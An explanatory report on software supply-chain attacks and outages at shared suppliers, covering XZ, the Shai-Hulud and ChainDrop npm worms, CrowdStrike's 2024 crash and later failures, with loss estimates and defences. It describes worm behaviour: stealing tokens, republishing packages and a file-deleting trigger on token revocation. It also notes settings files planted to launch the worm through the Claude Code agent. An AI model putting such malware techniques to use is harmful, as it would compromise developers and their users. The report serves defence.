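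The ransomware attack on Kaseya's VSA software directly affected fewer than 60 service firms, and through them up to 1,500 of their clients. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its 800 shops because a supplier of its checkout system used VSA. The attackers, REvil, asked for $70 million for a key that would unlock every victim's files. Kaseya obtained a working key three weeks later and said it had not paid.

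The MOVEit thefts of 2023 began on another holiday weekend. Many organisations ran MOVEit, a file-transfer program, on servers open to the internet. The criminal group Clop found a flaw in the program and copied files from as many servers as it could before the maker, Progress, released a patch four days later. Clop then threatened to publish the files. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million affected people.

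Like the Log4Shell attacks, the MOVEit attacks exploited a shared flaw in a software monoculture, but they also reached many victims through interconnection. British Airways and the BBC lost staff data because their payroll company used MOVEit. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists, estimated that Clop would earn $75 million to $100 million, mostly from a few victims that paid very large sums. Clop didn't lock any computers, so the victims could keep working. The Kaseya attack had far fewer victims, but they included shops that had to close.

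### The XZ back door

Whoever planted the XZ back door became a maintainer of the software instead of breaking into a supplier. One volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, while other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged the volunteer to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as evidence that even an update from a legitimate maintainer can be malicious.

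Jia Tan released the first version of XZ with the back door in February 2024. On several Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads the XZ library through another component. The back door would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems without logging in. Jia Tan hid it in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, where other programmers were more likely to look.

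Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing a database, noticed that logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than expected. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release. The back door had reached only test and early-access versions of Debian, Fedora and a few other systems, but the stable versions that most servers run would probably have adopted it over the following months. There is no known victim, but if the back door had slowed logins slightly less, it might have spread to a large part of the world's servers.

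### Package worms

JavaScript programmers get most of their shared code from npm, a registry owned by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Anyone who can publish a package there can reach everyone who installs it. On 8 September 2025, attackers used a fake login page to take over one programmer's account and added malicious code to 18 very popular packages. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes a researcher who marvelled that the attackers had compromised "billions of websites and apps" only to steal cryptocurrency. Developers removed the packages within hours.

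A week later the first large package worm appeared, and its author named it Shai-Hulud after the sandworms in the novel *Dune*. When a programmer installed a poisoned package, the worm searched the programmer's computer for passwords and tokens, the codes that let a program act on their owner's behalf, and sent them to its author. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it added itself to the other packages the programmer could publish and released them as new versions. Programmers who installed those new versions spread the worm further.

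Shai-Hulud could spread without exploiting a software flaw, unlike network worms such as Slammer, which could infect any machine with the flaw they exploited. But it could spread only through people who installed a poisoned package before its removal and whose computers held publishing credentials. These people are a small share of programmers, but each can infect thousands of others. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained traces of the worm.

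A second version of Shai-Hulud followed in November and published stolen secrets in more than 25,000 public repositories. NowSecure, a mobile security company, learned that month that compromised npm packages had exposed credentials from its build system, but found no evidence of harm to customers' data. In December, thieves released a malicious version of the browser extension made by Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet company, and took about $8.5 million from its users. The company believed that Shai-Hulud had exposed the credentials the thieves used.

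In May 2026, people who said they belonged to the criminal group TeamPCP published the source code for a newer version of the Shai-Hulud worm and invited others to modify it. The release followed an attack on TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript tools. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the TanStack attack led to a ransom demand against Grafana, but the intruders got no further than its GitHub environment.

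### ChainDrop

The next large worm, ChainDrop, appeared on 4 August 2026. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that the worm's author had based it heavily on the published code and increased the number of places it searched for credentials by almost 70%. In *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026), Likhith reconstructed the attack almost minute by minute for the security company StepSecurity.

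The attacker had taken over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained keyv, a library for storing data. At 09:02 UTC the attacker added the worm to keyv's public source code, along with a fake test that made the change look intentional. The project's own release system then built version 6.0.0 and published it at 09:35, with a valid certificate showing which source code it came from. Ten more of Wray's packages followed within an hour.

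By 10:46 the worm had published poisoned packages from ten organisations or individual accounts, often at about one package per second, according to SafeDep's *keyv and cacheable npm compromise* (2026). After that, it poisoned packages from only two more organisations. npm had begun removing the poisoned packages at 10:39 and replaced the poisoned keyv around 11:15. The timing suggests that removal slowed the worm, though it may also have been running out of publishers it could reach.

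ChainDrop could also spread through copies of the source code. It added settings files meant to start the worm when someone opened the project in VS Code, a code editor, or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that only the VS Code settings worked in the version it examined, because the Claude Code settings pointed to the wrong folder for the worm.

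### Counting the packages

Published totals for ChainDrop differ because researchers counted at different times and some reports confused packages with versions. A package is a single library, and the worm often released several malicious versions of each one.

| Count | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* | 434 | 1,381 |
| Aikido, as TechRadar quotes it | 868 | 1,381 |
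| Semgrep | 435 | 1,557 |
| Likhith | 444 | 2,212 |
| SafeDep | 444 | 2,234 |

The figure of over 1,300 packages comes from the headline of TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, but the article quotes the security company Aikido's count of 868 packages across 1,381 versions. *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the same number of versions but 434 packages. Since 868 is exactly twice 434, someone probably counted each package twice. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly refers to over 1,300 package versions. Semgrep's *It’s not npm-ver yet* (2026) covers a two-hour burst, while SafeDep's total runs to the last known release at 13:18. The best estimate is therefore 444 packages and slightly more than 2,200 versions, nearly half of them from the company ServiceTitan.

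The install figure in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) counts downloads of all versions of these packages in a normal month. Likhith's weekly figures for Wray's 11 packages total 515 million, or about 2.2 billion a month, so the figure is right as a measure of popularity. But Antipov (2026), in *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код*, points out that it cannot be a count of infected computers, since one project often uses several of the packages.

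The poisoned keyv was available for about 100 minutes. At the usual rate, people and build systems would have downloaded keyv about 1.5 million times in that time, but most of those downloads were probably of older versions, because npm projects commonly accept a new version automatically only if the first part of the version number stays the same. The poisoned release changed it from 5 to 6. Some of Wray's other packages kept the same first number and would have reached more projects automatically.

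### What harm ChainDrop did

Researchers have confirmed far less harm than the download figures suggest. SafeDep identified 12 organisations or individuals whose credentials the worm used to publish packages. Unit 42 detected the worm running in 10 separate environments and found 453 public repositories, in five GitHub accounts, that matched its method of storing stolen data. SafeDep found more than 1,000 such repositories. Repository counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because one account can hold many repositories and the worm normally sent data to a private server and used GitHub as a fallback.

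Unit 42 also saw connections on four continents between victims' networks and the attacker's server, so the true number is certainly higher than ten. Even less is known about what the attacker did with the credentials. Trust Wallet's users lost their money about a month after the worm that probably made the theft possible, and owners who did not know their credentials had been stolen would not have replaced them.

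Replacing credentials could also be dangerous, because the worm contained a program that checked every minute whether GitHub had cancelled a stolen token. If so, the program ran a command chosen by the attacker, which in the TanStack attack deleted the user's files. SafeDep advised victims to remove the program before cancelling any credentials. Unit 42 found that the sample it examined never installed the program automatically, and Wiz concluded that the attacker could activate it for chosen victims.

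Further outbreaks are likely because the malware's code is public. In October 2026 the same family appeared in a package from the company Tensorlake, according to Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026).

### Waiting before installing

Most malicious packages stay up only briefly, so users who wait a few days before installing a new version will usually avoid them. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that researchers found malicious versions of axios, a library with over 100 million weekly downloads, about three hours after their release in March 2026, and that the packages in the earlier s1ngularity attack stayed up for around four hours. Waiting 12 hours would have prevented infection in both cases. William Woodruff's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of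 the ten supply-chain attacks he examined lasted less than a week.

Datadog also found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one package within a day of its release. In July 2025 Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages automatically, began offering an optional delay before updating to a new release. By the end of April 2026 Tanaka and colleagues had found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted the delay. GitHub made a three-day delay the default in July 2026. People who install packages directly through npm do not benefit from that setting, and npm's own delay is off by default, according to blog.stephane-robert.info.

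*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only because other people install first and suffer the attack. That is partly true, but automated scanners also examine new packages. StepSecurity's scanner flagged the ChainDrop packages within minutes of publication, and would have even if nobody had installed them. The objection applies better to attacks that scanners miss, such as the XZ back door, which Freund discovered because he was using an early version.

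With a worm, people who wait also protect others. Suppose each infected publisher would infect R others before npm removed the packages, and a share c of publishers wait until after the removal. Each infected publisher then infects

R (1 − c)

others on average, and the outbreak shrinks if this is below one. If R is 3, it is enough for slightly more than two-thirds of publishers to wait, and those who install immediately become safer too. Nobody has measured R for ChainDrop.

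Datadog warns that patient attackers may respond by making their code wait as well. SolarWinds' attackers had already done this in 2020.

### Credentials, install scripts and rebuilding

Anyone who steals a long-lived npm publishing token can use it to release packages. Trusted publishing removes the need for such a token by giving a short-lived credential to a particular build process. The axios attacker used a stolen long-lived token, as did ChainDrop in much of its later spread, and trusted publishing would have made both attacks harder. But the keyv attacker controlled the source code, so the normal release system published the poisoned version through trusted publishing. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an additional step in which a maintainer has to approve each release before it appears. That would probably have stopped the keyv release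 unless the attacker had also taken over Wray's npm account.

ChainDrop ran during installation through a script that npm started automatically. npm 12, released four weeks earlier, no longer runs such scripts unless the user allows them (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). Many programmers were evidently still using older versions. The change also does not stop malicious code that runs after installation. On 14 July, six days after the release of npm 12, Microsoft (2026) identified poisoned packages from the AsyncAPI project whose malicious code ran when a program loaded them.

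Reproducible builds defend against the method used on SolarWinds. Developers set up the build so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. A second party can then repeat the build and compare the results, so an attacker who changes a file on one build server must make the same change on the other to avoid detection. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results. The evidence for this defence comes mainly from analysing which past attacks it would have exposed.

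| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Would waiting seven days have helped? | Would a separate build from the source code have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | More than eight months | No | Yes |
| XZ | Five weeks | No | Yes, if built from the public repository |
| Axios | About three hours | Yes | Yes |
| keyv | About 100 minutes | Yes | No |

The attacker had changed keyv's public source code, so a rebuild would have matched the poisoned release exactly. But Microsoft found no corresponding source change for many of ChainDrop's later packages, so comparing a rebuild with the release would have revealed the tampering in those.

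### Waiting and patching

Waiting a week before installing updates is compatible with the lesson of WannaCry, which was to install patches promptly. That worm appeared 59 days after the patch, so an organisation that waited a week would still have had 52 days to install it. Waiting conflicts seriously with the need to fix flaws like the one in React, which attackers exploited within hours of the announcement.

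*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (GitHub, 2026) describes a policy that resolves much of the conflict by applying the three-day wait only to ordinary updates. Security updates still open immediately. This works if somebody has identified the update as a security fix, which often happens late. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, 2026) found that npm vulnerabilities became public an average of about 19 days after a fix was available. Someone who waited seven days would typically install the fix 12 days before the announcement, but attackers can compare the old and new versions of an open-source package and find the flaw before it is announced.

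Earlier announcements would let users install fixes without waiting, but would also alert attackers sooner. Users cannot rely only on a publisher's claim that an update is urgent, since REvil called its ransomware a hot-fix. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* notes that a delay holds back urgent repairs and malicious releases alike. Sonatype has a commercial interest here because it sells a product that checks packages before installation, but the point is sound. An exemption for security fixes is safe only if someone other than the publisher confirms that the flaw and the repair are real.

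## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and later failures at shared suppliers

CrowdStrike, an American company, sells a security program called Falcon, mainly to large organisations. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty Falcon file that crashed millions of Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and other customers. Like the malicious SolarWinds updates, the file arrived as an automatic update from a trusted supplier, but the fault in CrowdStrike's file was accidental.

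### The twenty-first field

Each customer's computer runs a part of Falcon that CrowdStrike calls the sensor. Customers could choose to keep the sensor a version or two behind. But CrowdStrike also sent small files listing new patterns of suspicious behaviour to all customers at once, so that Falcon could detect new attacks quickly.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash. In February 2024 the company had added a template for detecting attacks that use named pipes, which pass data between Windows programs. The template's definition listed 21 fields that a pattern could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

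On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. To check that field, the sensor read past the end of the list of 20 values and treated whatever came next in memory as an address, which was invalid. In an ordinary program, this error would have stopped only that program, but part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer.

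CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch for five months. The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st field. The software that checked new files before release was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, as the template's definition specified. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template with one sample pattern but did not run every later pattern through the sensor before release. Microsoft's certification tests covered each new sensor together with the files current at the time, but not files that CrowdStrike wrote afterwards.

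### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had been switched off but not those that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so most of the crashed computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file. Someone usually had to start each computer in a recovery mode and delete the bad file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit key, and some companies kept their keys on servers that had crashed too.

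Repairing 8.5 million computers at 15 minutes each would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of work for one person. Ten days after the release, the number of sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

### Why under 1% of Windows computers was enough

Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows devices. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported the estimate the day after the outage. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, attributed the wide effects to "the use of CrowdStrike by enterprises that run many critical services" (Gately, 2024, *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices*). CrowdStrike had about 29,000 customers, so the average customer had roughly 300 affected computers.

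Suppose 100 hospitals have 1,000 computers each, and 1% of all the computers fail. If the failures are random, each hospital loses about ten and can carry on. If one hospital has the faulty program on every computer and the others do not use it, that hospital loses all 1,000. A security program is especially likely to cause this kind of failure, because it protects an organisation properly only if it is on nearly every machine. Spare computers and backup servers usually run it too.

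Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights worldwide on the first day. Most recovered within two or three days, but Delta Air Lines took about five, partly because its system for assigning crews could not keep up with the backlog of changes even after its computers were working again.

### What the outage cost

The most widely cited estimate comes from Parametrix, a cloud outage insurer. It put the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Health care accounted for $1.94 billion, banking for $1.15 billion and airlines for $860 million. Parametrix modelled these losses from information about which companies depended on the affected systems, rather than adding up losses the companies had reported.

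Delta reported that it lost about $500 million and cancelled more than 7,000 flights, according to Aviation News Online's *Delta can pursue lawsuit against CrowdStrike over IT outage*. This allows a partial check of Parametrix's model, which estimated that six airlines lost an average of $143 million. If Delta's figure is right, either the other five lost only about $70 million each or the model's total for airlines is too low. An industry average also doesn't show how losses differ between an airline that recovers in two days and one that needs five.

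Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Parametrix's Fortune 500 figure leaves out smaller businesses, governments and most foreign companies. Its chief executive, Jonatan Hatzor, told Reuters the total loss worldwide could be around $15 billion.

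Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who had been scanning the internet-facing services of 2,232 American hospitals, found that 759 of the hospitals (34%) lost at least one service during the outage. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly supported patient care, for example by providing access to health records or medical scans. More than half came back within six hours, but about 8% took longer than two days. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that these hospitals used Falcon, and that Microsoft's cloud service had a separate outage at about the same time. The researchers' scans also could not detect failures inside a hospital's own network, so the study may have missed some failures as well as counted unrelated ones. It does not show whether any patients were harmed.

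### Staged release

After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for its pattern files. It now tries each update on its own computers first, then sends it to a small group of customers, and then to larger groups. After each stage, its engineers wait and check reports from the computers, and continue only if the computers are still working. Customers can also decide when and where to install new patterns. CrowdStrike fixed the original error and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list.

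A first stage of even one test computer would probably have caught the July fault, because the crash came almost immediately on any computer running a recent sensor. Rarer faults need a larger first stage. If a fault has a chance q of appearing on any one computer during the waiting period, the chance that at least one of n computers reveals it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a fault appears on one computer in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 computers has only a 10% chance of revealing it, while a first stage of 30,000 has a 95% chance. But if a fault depends on conditions that do not occur during the waiting period, no number of computers will reveal it. The year-2000 problem and the defect that stopped Microsoft's email service in 2026 were both faults of this kind.

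Staging also delays protection for customers in the later groups. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect most of its targets before a supplier had finished the first stage. Most attacks are much slower, so waiting an hour or two between stages usually does little harm compared with what CrowdStrike's customers suffered. The supplier can shorten the wait when an attack is under way.

Microsoft made changes to reduce the harm if a faulty update still got through. It required the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, and in 2025 it gave some of them an early version of a Windows interface that lets their products run outside the kernel. For a product running there, an error like the one in July 2024 would stop the product but not the computer. CrowdStrike warned in its 2024 analysis that much work remained before a security product could run entirely outside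 the kernel. Microsoft also added a recovery feature for computers that repeatedly fail to start, which lets them connect to the internet and download a repair. This would remove most of the manual repair work, provided the computer can get online.

### The Delta lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It alleged gross negligence, in part because CrowdStrike had released the file without staged deployment, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed parts of the case but allowed Delta to pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower claim of fraud. She cited Delta's argument that a test on one computer would have revealed the error, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

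CrowdStrike's lawyer said that Delta would either lose or recover no more than "single-digit millions of dollars". Software contracts usually limit what a customer can claim, and courts are more willing to set such limits aside for gross negligence than for an ordinary mistake, so the outcome could affect how much other suppliers spend on testing. In June 2026 CrowdStrike told investors that it and Delta were still exchanging evidence. It also reported that in May a federal appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by airline passengers.

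So far, CrowdStrike has paid for only a small part of the damage. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to CrowdStrike's accounts, lists incident expenses, after insurance, of $60 million in the year to January 2025 and $118 million in the following year. The company had recorded another $18 million by April 2026. The total of $196 million is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate for the Fortune 500, though it excludes discounts that CrowdStrike gave its customers. Some customers have recovered money privately. United Airlines' insurer argues that other parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

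### Change Healthcare

Five months before the CrowdStrike outage, a failure at Change Healthcare stopped payments across American medicine, although its customers' own computers still worked. The company, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to insurance companies and sends payments back. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year.

On 12 February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to enter Change Healthcare through a remote login page that did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they encrypted its systems. UnitedHealth disconnected Change Healthcare from everyone else, which kept the ransomware from spreading but also cut off payments. Hospitals could not bill insurers, and many pharmacies could not check whether a patient's insurance would cover a prescription. Some services returned within weeks, while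 others took months.

The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March. Of those that answered, 94% reported financial effects and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. Hospitals with serious problems may have been more likely to answer, but given these percentages, the effects were almost certainly widespread.

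UnitedHealth put its costs for 2024 at $3.1 billion, about $2.2 billion for the response and $0.9 billion in lost business. It also lent about $9 billion to hospitals and doctors who were waiting for payment. The loans don't count as losses, since insurers eventually paid most of the delayed claims. But hospitals and doctors also lost money on extra staff time, borrowing elsewhere and claims that missed insurers' deadlines, and those losses are much harder to add up.

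A hospital could switch to a competing payment network, but it first had to connect its billing software to that network and register with each insurer, which could take weeks. Customers of companies hit by NotPetya had likewise done much better if they already had several suppliers.

### Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover spread losses in the other direction, from a customer to its suppliers. The British carmaker shut down its systems at the start of September 2025 after intruders broke in, and did not begin to restart production until 8 October. Its British factories normally build about 5,000 cars a week. Car factories keep few parts in stock, so suppliers lost their orders almost at once. They also had few other buyers, since a company that makes seats for one Land Rover model cannot sell them to another manufacturer.

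The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the incident cost the British economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. It based its model of the losses on the fall in production and what was known about the supply chain. Jaguar Land Rover bore more than half of the cost. The remainder averages less than £190,000 per organisation, but some small suppliers sold nearly everything they made to the carmaker and had little cash in reserve. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help Jaguar Land Rover pay its suppliers.

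Official statistics show that British car production fell by more than a quarter in September 2025, which reduced the country's output that month by nearly 0.2%. The risk modelling company Kovrr had estimated Britain's losses from the CrowdStrike outage at £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion. One carmaker's stoppage therefore cost Britain about as much as the CrowdStrike outage, which hit thousands of organisations directly.

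### Amazon and Cloudflare

Amazon rents out computing power from groups of data centres that it calls regions. Its oldest region, US East in Virginia, is one of the most widely used, and many of Amazon's own services elsewhere depend on it. On 20 October 2025, two automated programs there tried at the same time to update the internet addresses of a database service called DynamoDB. One was running late and replaced the new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list, leaving no addresses. The database still worked, but other programs could not find it.

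Amazon restored the addresses in under three hours. By then, the systems that start new virtual computers had a large backlog, and the incident lasted about 15 hours in all. It interrupted payment apps, games, British banks and many other services. Parametrix estimated direct losses of $500 million to $650 million for American companies, about a tenth of its estimate for the Fortune 500 in July 2024. Amazon's engineers could repair the fault centrally, and customers had no computers to restart by hand. Companies that could run their services from another region lost less.

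Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. About a fifth of websites use it. On 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the length of a settings file used to detect automated visitors. The file then exceeded the 200-entry limit of the software that read it, and the software crashed. As in the CrowdStrike outage, a settings file that the company's own software could not handle had gone to every machine at once.

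Cloudflare owned the affected machines, so its engineers could replace the file without help from customers. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was back to normal in less than six. An airline whose website was down for three hours could still fly, whereas in July 2024 some airlines could not check in passengers or assign crews. Cloudflare's 25-minute outage in December 2025 also came from a setting that was sent to its whole network at once, and the company then announced that it would release settings in stages, as it already did with software.

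### Microsoft's email outage

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 began with a July update that fixed an earlier problem in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft released the update in stages around the world over several weeks, and it then ran for more than three months without trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

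The update contained a defect that made processes on a busy server wait for one another to release a shared resource. The more processor cores a server had, the worse the problem became. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft had tested the update under heavy load, but on weaker machines with fewer cores.

On 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes to planned maintenance. At the same time, North America was at its busiest, and Microsoft's chat service, Teams, had moved its traffic to the same gateway after a problem elsewhere. These conditions would not have stopped the service without the defect. Microsoft ran two gateways of different designs so that one could take over from the other. The switch kept Teams running at first, but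 it also added traffic to the gateway with the defect.

When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to others, which then became more likely to fail in the same way. Suppose 100 servers each run at 60% of their capacity. If 14 are unavailable, the rest run at about 70%. If 80 are unavailable, the remaining 20 would need to handle three times their capacity. In the actual outage, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding within two hours. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but did not.

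Servers that engineers restarted failed again as soon as the waiting traffic reached them. Because the change was months old, Microsoft could not quickly reverse it by its normal method, and its engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* dates the impact from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. Redmond (2026) reports the same duration, 23 hours and 50 minutes, in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, although his own email returned after about 18 hours.

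Estimates of insured losses from the Microsoft outage vary widely. The ratings agency Morningstar DBRS expected $300 million to $500 million and the insurance broker Acrisure $700 million, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026). Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reports a range of $100 million to $1 billion. CyberCube expected less. It also estimated insured losses for the CrowdStrike and Amazon outages, so using its figures to compare the three avoids some of the differences between forecasters.

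| Outage | Shared component | Length | CyberCube's estimate of insured losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security program on customers' computers | 78 minutes until withdrawal, then days of repairs | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Database service in one region | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Gateway to email and related services | 23 hours 50 minutes | Probably under $100 million, at most $350 million |

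The Microsoft outage lasted longer than those at Amazon and Cloudflare, but its customers could still telephone or use another messaging service. CyberCube found little mention of lost revenue and explained that email is "not in the critical transaction path of most businesses". Some policies also exclude failures not caused by an attack, and many pay only after the first 8 to 12 hours. Insured-loss figures therefore leave out much of the lost working time, and the true cost could be several times higher.

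## Whether the largest incidents have grown

Whether the largest incidents have grown depends first on how size is measured. The Morris worm of 1988 probably reached a larger share of the internet than any worm since. Conficker and the CrowdStrike failure affected far more machines, and the highest published loss estimates are for SoBig and MyDoom, two email worms from 2003 and 2004.

### The best-known incidents side by side

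The table gives losses in 2023 prices. The last column shows each loss as a share of US output in the year of the incident, even when much of the harm fell on other countries.

| Incident | Machines or organisations | Share of a wider population | Loss | Loss as a share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 machines | 2% to 10% of the internet | $0.4 million to $50 million | At most 0.0004% |
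| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 machines | Under 0.4% of the internet | Up to $4.5 billion | Up to 0.025% |
| Slammer, 2003 | 75,000 machines | Under 0.1% of the internet, over 90% of vulnerable machines | No reliable total | |
| SoBig, 2003 | No agreed count | | $65 billion | 0.34% |
| MyDoom, 2004 | No agreed count | | $67 billion | 0.34% |
| Conficker, 2008 | A few million to over 10 million machines | Roughly 1% of computers or less | No reliable total | |
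| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 machines | About 0.02% of computers | $4.8 billion | 0.02% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About 90,000 machines at Maersk and Merck alone | Unknown | $4 billion to $12 billion | 0.02% to 0.05% |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Under 18,000 organisations exposed, about 110 exploited | About half of Orion's users exposed | $0.1 billion insured | Under 0.001% |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | One supplier and its customers | 94% of hospitals in a survey reported financial effects | $3 billion for its owner | 0.01% |
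| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million machines | Under 1% of Windows computers | $5 billion to $15 billion | 0.02% to 0.05% |

The number of machines in the largest incidents grew enormously until about 2003 and has hardly grown since. Microsoft counted 8 million or more computers infected by the Blaster worm that year, close to the number that CrowdStrike's faulty file stopped in 2024.

The largest incidents have shrunk as a share of all connected computers, but an incident that affects a tiny share of them can affect most of an industry. Change Healthcare's failure had financial effects on nearly all the American hospitals that answered a survey, whereas WannaCry disrupted only about a third of England's hospital trusts.

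The loss figures for SoBig, MyDoom and WannaCry, and the upper figure for NotPetya, come from Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*. He looked for published estimates of attacks since 1998 that hit several companies and cost at least $800 million in 2023 prices. He found 21, which cost $310 billion in total. About 93% of that falls in the years 1998 to 2008, with $187 billion in 2003 and 2004 alone. The remaining 7% is about $22 billion for the next 15 years, and WannaCry and NotPetya account for $16.7 billion of it. The rest is enough for only about six other attacks at the $800 million minimum, so by these figures large attacks became both rarer and less costly.

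The early estimates are hard to believe. Johansmeyer warns that information on how people arrived at them is "virtually non-existent", and that many come from news sites and company blogs. By the highest estimate, the CrowdStrike failure cost about $1,700 per computer. At that rate, MyDoom would have had to hit 39 million machines to reach its estimated cost, several times as many as Conficker hit. In 2024, International Monetary Fund economists Barbosa, Chen and colleagues reported that direct losses from all known cyber incidents since 2020 came to almost $28 billion, less than half the estimate for MyDoom alone. The early estimates may include the time office workers spent deleting infected emails, whereas reported direct losses leave out most such costs.

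Excluding the doubtful estimates from 2003 to 2007, the most expensive incidents are NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure. By the highest estimates, each cost about three times as much as Code Red in constant prices and twice as much as a share of output. By the lowest, each cost about the same as Code Red.

Even with perfect figures, a list like this could not establish a trend, because each incident was chosen for its size or fame. Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate and their sizes follow the same distribution every year. The largest incident in 40 years then has a 50% chance of falling in the last 20. If three-quarters of the incidents happen in the last 20 years, that chance rises to 75%, even though the typical incident has not grown. To find out whether large incidents have become more common relative to small ones, researchers need databases that include both.

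### Estimating the tail index

Researchers often describe the incidents above some threshold u with a power law. The chance that one of these incidents exceeds a larger size x is then

(u / x)^a

where a is the tail index. To estimate a, they compare each incident with the threshold and take logarithms. For n incidents with sizes x₁ to xₙ, the estimate is

a = n / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)]

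Very large incidents increase the sum and so lower the index, a. Suppose a database has five breaches above a threshold of 50,000 records: 100,000, 200,000, 500,000, 2 million and 10 million. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold add up to 13.4, so a is 5/13.4, or 0.37. Without the largest breach, it would be 0.50. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is about a/√n. That is 0.17 for these five breaches and would be 0.05 for 50 breaches with the same index.

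Another method is to rank the incidents from largest to smallest and plot rank against size, both on logarithmic scales. If the power law holds, the points lie near a straight line, and the line's steepness is the index.

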